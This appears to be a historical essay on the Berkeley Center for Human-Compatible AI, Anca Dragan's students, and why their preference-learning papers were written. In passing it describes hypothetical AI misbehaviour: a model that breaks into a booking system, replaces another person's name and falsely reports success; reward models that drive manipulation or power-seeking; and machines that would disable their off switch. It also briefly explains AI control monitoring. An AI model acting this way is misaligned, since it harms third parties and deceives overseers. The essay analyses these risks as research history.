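We can't know what Dragan and her students would have written if Russell had never founded the center. But we can compare papers that the same people wrote for different reasons, and compare these researchers with others who had similar training and never took up alignment.

### The reasons given in ten papers

The table covers ten papers that Dragan wrote with colleagues and students between 2012 and 2020. All deal with inferring goals, or with whether a robot should do what a person tells it. The selection leaves out most of her work on how robots should move around people, so it makes alignment look more common in her research than it was.

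| Paper | Field of the conference | Main reasons for the work |
|---|---|---|
| *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) | Robotics | Steering an arm with many joints is slow and awkward |
| *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) | HRI | People need to see early what a robot is reaching for |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | Machine learning | Machines with the wrong purpose may be hard to stop; designers also need usable systems |
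| *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) | AI | A machine may have a reason to disable its off switch |
| *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) | AI | Advanced AI could be catastrophic; cars must also know when to obey |
| *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) | Robotics | Workplace robots and advanced AI must both learn what people want |
| *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) | Robot learning | Robots treat a person's push as a disturbance and ignore what it reveals |
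| *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) | Robotics | People struggle to demonstrate or score the driving they want |
| *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) | Robotics | Engineers go back and forth tuning one reward for many environments |
| *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) | Machine learning | Robots can learn from many kinds of behavior |

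Eight of these papers date from Dragan's time at Berkeley. In four, the authors justified the work partly by the dangers of advanced AI. In three, they argued from problems that robots and their designers already had. In the eighth, the 2020 paper, they mentioned more capable AI mainly in a closing statement on broader impact.

Dragan was an author of all eight papers, so her presence can't explain the difference, but Hadfield-Menell's might. He co-wrote all four papers that appeal to the dangers of advanced AI but only one of the other four, and Russell was an author of three of the first group. Four papers picked at random from the eight would all have Hadfield-Menell as an author only about 7% of the time. Eight hand-picked papers can't support a proper statistical test, but Hadfield-Menell had turned to alignment before the center opened, which fits the pattern. Particular people seem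 to have brought the worry about advanced AI into these papers, whether or not there was a center.

Authors also adapt their reasons to their readers. The three papers that argue from robotics all went to robotics or robot-learning conferences, while three of the four that mention advanced AI went to conferences on AI or machine learning. The fourth, on people who teach and robots that expect to be taught, presented both motives to roboticists. Hadfield-Menell had been working on alignment for about three years when the 2018 paper on reward design appeared, yet he and his coauthors gave its robotics audience a reason that any robotics engineer would accept. The paper doesn't mention advanced AI, but that doesn't show that he had stopped worrying about it.

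In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch, the center's research scientist, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal discussed why papers might not mention the risk AI poses to humanity's survival. They wrote that most research relevant to that risk also bears on smaller problems of safety and ethics, and that authors tend to cite those problems because they are more concrete. They added that the subject first became popular as science fiction, which deterred some academics. If they were right, published papers understate how much their authors worried about advanced AI.

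Funding is no better as a guide to motive, since Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the robot-arm study, which never mentions advanced AI.

### Researchers who knew the same methods

Andrew Ng worked out the first IRL algorithms with Russell and brought the method closer to robotics with Abbeel. But in her 2024 talk, Dragan cited him as an example of a very smart person who regards worries about misaligned AI as science fiction. Russell and Ng started from the same paper but reached opposite conclusions about the danger, so working on the mathematics of inferring rewards does not by itself lead researchers to worry about advanced AI.

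Abbeel is a closer comparison because he belonged to the center from the start. He co-wrote the papers on CIRL and the off switch with Russell, and Open Philanthropy later gave him a safety grant of his own. Yet robot learning remained his main subject, and his laboratory did not become an alignment group. CHAI lists among his achievements teaching helicopters aerobatic maneuvers that only exceptional human pilots can perform. A student who did change subject probably needed a reason beyond membership, funding and co-authorship, such as a personal conviction or close supervision by someone who shared it.

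Before 2016, researchers at other universities had worked on learning from comparisons and corrections, and on assisting a person whose goal is unknown. Robots would very probably have learned from demonstrations, comparisons and corrections even if the center had never opened, though perhaps somewhat later and with different models of human behavior.

The off-switch game has no comparable precedent in robotics. The problem came from the AI-risk community, which also produced the closest work. Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleagues examined the problem in 2015, and in 2016 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published work on agents that people can safely interrupt. Research on off switches would probably have continued without the Berkeley group. But the group treated a person's decision to press the switch as evidence about what she wants,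 much as roboticists already treated her movements. An important part of its answer therefore came from methods already used in robotics and reinforcement learning.

Concern about AI was also common among machine learning researchers outside the center. Critch and Krueger quoted a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of people who had published at a leading machine learning conference the year before. Forty-eight percent of respondents thought society should give more priority to research on minimizing AI's risks, and 12% thought it should give less. The median respondent put the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer such a survey. Even so, a Berkeley student in 2016 could easily have met this concern outside the center, but would have had more trouble finding a professor to supervise a thesis on it or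 a technical problem that a robotics student could start solving.

### How an AI-risk researcher rated the work

Some members of the center wrote openly about human extinction. In May 2020, the center announced "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)," a report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. The announcement describes the report's main new concept, prepotence, as a property weaker than superintelligence that is likely to arise earlier and is enough to threaten humanity's survival. The report was for researchers who already had some interest in the subject, so Critch and Krueger spent little effort persuading skeptics.

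They listed twenty-nine research directions that might reduce the risk. The sixth is preference learning, and the ninth concerns how to shut AI systems down or hand control back to people. They warned that methods that work on present systems might fail on more powerful ones and give people a false sense of security. They also expected researchers to pursue many of the directions for reasons unrelated to extinction. Their expectation supports the reframing view, since both wanted more research on existential risk and had no reason to play down its influence.

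In November 2020, Critch scored existing research areas out of 10 in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. One score was for helpfulness, meaning how much contributing to an area, or learning from it, might reduce the existential risk from AI. He hoped the scores would help students and established researchers who were thinking of changing areas to reduce that risk, the kind of people Open Philanthropy had wanted the center to attract. The table shows some of the scores, including how neglected he thought each area had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030.

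| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimizing side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning, which the center's roboticists had published on most, gets the lowest score for helpfulness in this table. The scores for neglect suggest this is partly because Critch thought plenty of people were already working on it by 2020 and that it would need no extra help by 2030. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he discussed which alignment problems industry would solve anyway. That part of his forecast has held up well, because AI companies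 went on to use RLHF widely for language models.

The center's early papers may have helped draw researchers to preference learning by showing that it was worth studying. Critch put the neglect of the subject at 5 in 2015, when Hadfield-Menell was turning to it, and at 1 in 2020. His score for HRI fell only from 5 to 4 over the same period. The 2017 work on learning from comparisons by Christiano and colleagues may also have drawn researchers to preference learning.

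Human-robot interaction (HRI) scores much higher than preference learning, which makes the ratings hard to use for judging Dragan's group. The study in which people pushed a robot arm belongs to both areas, and it would score 1 for helpfulness as preference learning but 6 as HRI. Critch scored areas rather than papers, and a single number can't separate a paper's method from the community it belongs to. He also worked at the center and had come to it from the AI-risk community, so the ratings are an insider's opinion of his robotics colleagues' fields. Still, he evidently didn't think that taking the risk seriously meant leaving robotics for more abstract work.

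### Where the researchers went

Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor at MIT, where he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. He says the group studies the inner workings of present-day AI systems, looks for reliable ways to learn from people's feedback, and designs social and multi-agent arrangements for overseeing AI. Of these, learning from feedback most directly continues his work at Berkeley. He started in robotics but doesn't mention robots in his summary of the group's research.

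Shah moved further from preference inference. By his sixth year as a doctoral student, when he surveyed two years of research in *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he was looking for ways to specify good behavior without a reward function. He was best known for a weekly newsletter about alignment. In December 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.

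Concern about catastrophic misalignment led Shah to leave his first research subject. He told Wiblin that such misalignment was plausible enough to justify his career, but that he knew of no argument strong enough to make him expect it by default. One of his reasons was that companies were running reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most. He thought this was more likely to teach a model to seek short-term reward than to pursue goals that span years.

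When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named work on AI control by Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. Control researchers study how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its developers, for instance by having a model they trust monitor a stronger one they don't. Shah expected his team to rely on control arguments in the medium term to show that misalignment would not make Gemini dangerous when used inside the company. He had stayed in alignment, but control differs from the preference inference studied in Dragan's laboratory. Robots there inferred what a person wanted so that they could help her, whereas control is meant to keep people safe even if the model's goals are wrong.

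Most of the researchers who had come to the center's subject through robotics collaborations stayed in robotics. Bajcsy and Bobu went on to lead robotics groups at Carnegie Mellon and MIT. Sadigh was working on human-robot interaction at Stanford when Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) quoted her and Hadfield-Menell. In the article, both gave reasons that someone with no opinion about superintelligence could accept. Sadigh said that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer that it should avoid collisions, but they turn out to want much more, and a car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly. Hadfield-Menell said that designers have to foresee the effects of every incentive they give a system and often get it wrong.

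Dragan treats Sadigh's research as part of the history of alignment. She told an audience in 2024 that Sadigh had been doing RLHF "before it was cool" and grouped this work with CIRL and Shah's research on what can be learned from people's surroundings. But Dragan was describing her own path, which she said had run through her students' projects. A supervisor can fairly see a project as a step toward alignment even if the student who did it sees it as a better way to program a car. Russell's count of papers relevant to the center likewise may not reflect how the researchers saw their own work.

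Fisac is harder to classify. Dragan said at the end of 2023 that Fisac, by then a professor at Princeton, and Hadfield-Menell were running their own alignment groups, but Fisac's group is called the Safe Robotics Lab. Both descriptions can be right, since he had hoped as a student that work on robot safety would also help with the long-term problem.

Roughly, the students who focused on alignment at Berkeley now work in alignment, and those who worked with Dragan as roboticists now lead robotics groups. The center seems to have given people with different aims a reason to write papers together. It probably didn't convert many roboticists to alignment, since we would expect more of them to have left robotics if it had.

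The center's link with robotics may also have weakened. CHAI's roster lists seven research fellows, and none of their entries mentions robots. Their subjects include reinforcement learning, language, political economy, and agents that might escape human control. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at CHAI until 2023, founded FAR.AI, which hosted Dragan's talks in 2023 and 2024. But the roster is out of date. One professor's entry still describes a July 2018 move as upcoming, and Dragan's mentions her work on robots but not her work at Google DeepMind.

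### How Dragan's worry changed

Dragan is the clearest case of a roboticist who ended up leading alignment work. In December 2023, she announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley to direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She said that advances in AI's capabilities had persuaded her to contribute in industry as well. Her responsibilities would range from the company's current models to long-term risks. She also co-wrote a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks.

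Robots had given Dragan little cause for alarm. In her first year, a photograph on the cover of Berkeley's engineering magazine appeared to show a robot pouring her coffee. Dragan explained that the robot couldn't pour coffee, and that one person had created the effect by pouring liquid nitrogen while another blew air. Programs that acted in games and simulations were improving much faster than robots, but outside games nobody could write down what counted as winning.

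As language models improved, she worried less about robots that don't know what people want and more about models that know and still pursue something else. Developers have no reliable way to turn what a model knows about human values into its training goal. Instead, they train a separate reward model on people's feedback, and that reward model can be wrong in several ways.

Sometimes the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks an AI model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model breaks into the booking system, replaces someone else's name with the user's and reports success. The user sees a reservation and approves, so the training rewards the break-in.

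Other errors come from behavior that is good in small amounts and bad in large ones. Suppose a little persuasion helps a model teach, but anything beyond five units is manipulation. People rate one unit at 1 point and two units at 2. If training never goes above two units, a reward model that fits a straight line to the ratings will give ten units a score of 10. A system that is good at maximizing the score will then manipulate people as much as it can. Dragan gave the pursuit of power as another example, since a model may need to seek a little power to finish a task.

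A harmful option may also never appear in training. Dragan connected this with the lava example in inverse reward design. In her updated example, a model learns to make people feel happy. Much later, new science lets it give them a false view of the world in which everything seems wonderful. Nothing in its training showed that people would object.

An imperfect reward does limited harm as long as the system pursues it clumsily. The danger grows if the system can plan well in situations unlike those it trained on. Dragan suggested one way this might happen. A language model learns to predict what people will write and do next, and to predict well, it may learn to infer people's goals and how they would pursue them. It would then have a general ability to plan toward goals, and reinforcement learning would only need to direct that ability at a goal that produced good behavior during training.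 Dragan said the weakness of reinforcement learning had once reassured her but no longer did. She offered this account as one possibility among several, without evidence that any existing model worked this way.

The change in Dragan's worry also affects how much people can rely on correcting a system. A robot that wrongly believes its owner wants the cards put away has no reason to hide what it is doing, unlike a model that knows its owner would object, so the owner can stop it and explain. Dragan's argument that the mistaken robot is easier to correct assumes that developers train models to ask before they do anything consequential. Even the honest robot could destroy the house of cards before anyone noticed.

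Her earlier research still influenced her recommendations. She said one lesson from her time at Berkeley was that models should remain uncertain about the reward function. Developers usually use RLHF to fit a single best estimate of that function. A reward model that tracked its uncertainty could assign low confidence to its estimate for ten units of persuasion when its feedback covered only two. This wouldn't help if the feedback was consistently biased, because the model would then become confident of something false.

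Critch was right that AI companies would take up preference learning, which they did by having systems learn from comparisons. But by Dragan's account in 2024, they had not generally built systems that stay uncertain about the reward, as the center's papers on CIRL, the off switch and inverse reward design required.

### What later careers reveal about 2016

Dragan's present job leading alignment work at a major AI company doesn't show that her early papers were about advanced AI. We would also expect a roboticist to get such a job if she was good at learning from human feedback just as that skill became valuable to companies that build language models.

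Suppose that 80% of researchers who worried about advanced AI in 2016 were working on AI safety ten years later, compared with 40% of those who didn't worry. If we started with even odds that a researcher had been worried, learning that she now works on safety would raise the probability only to two-thirds. The real percentages are unknown, and the growth of AI companies since 2022 has probably brought them closer together. A career in robotics is equally weak evidence about whether a researcher was worried, since Fisac could stay in that field because of his long-term concern.

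Choices that required sacrifice or risk at the time are better evidence. Shah gave up a subject after three years of doctoral work, and Hadfield-Menell turned to alignment when, as he remembers it, talk of existential risk was close to taboo in his field. Dragan didn't have to choose between robotics and alignment, because the same project could improve a robot arm and serve as a small example of the alignment problem. We therefore can't tell from her publications which mattered more to her in 2016, and she did not have to step away from her robotics laboratory until 2023.
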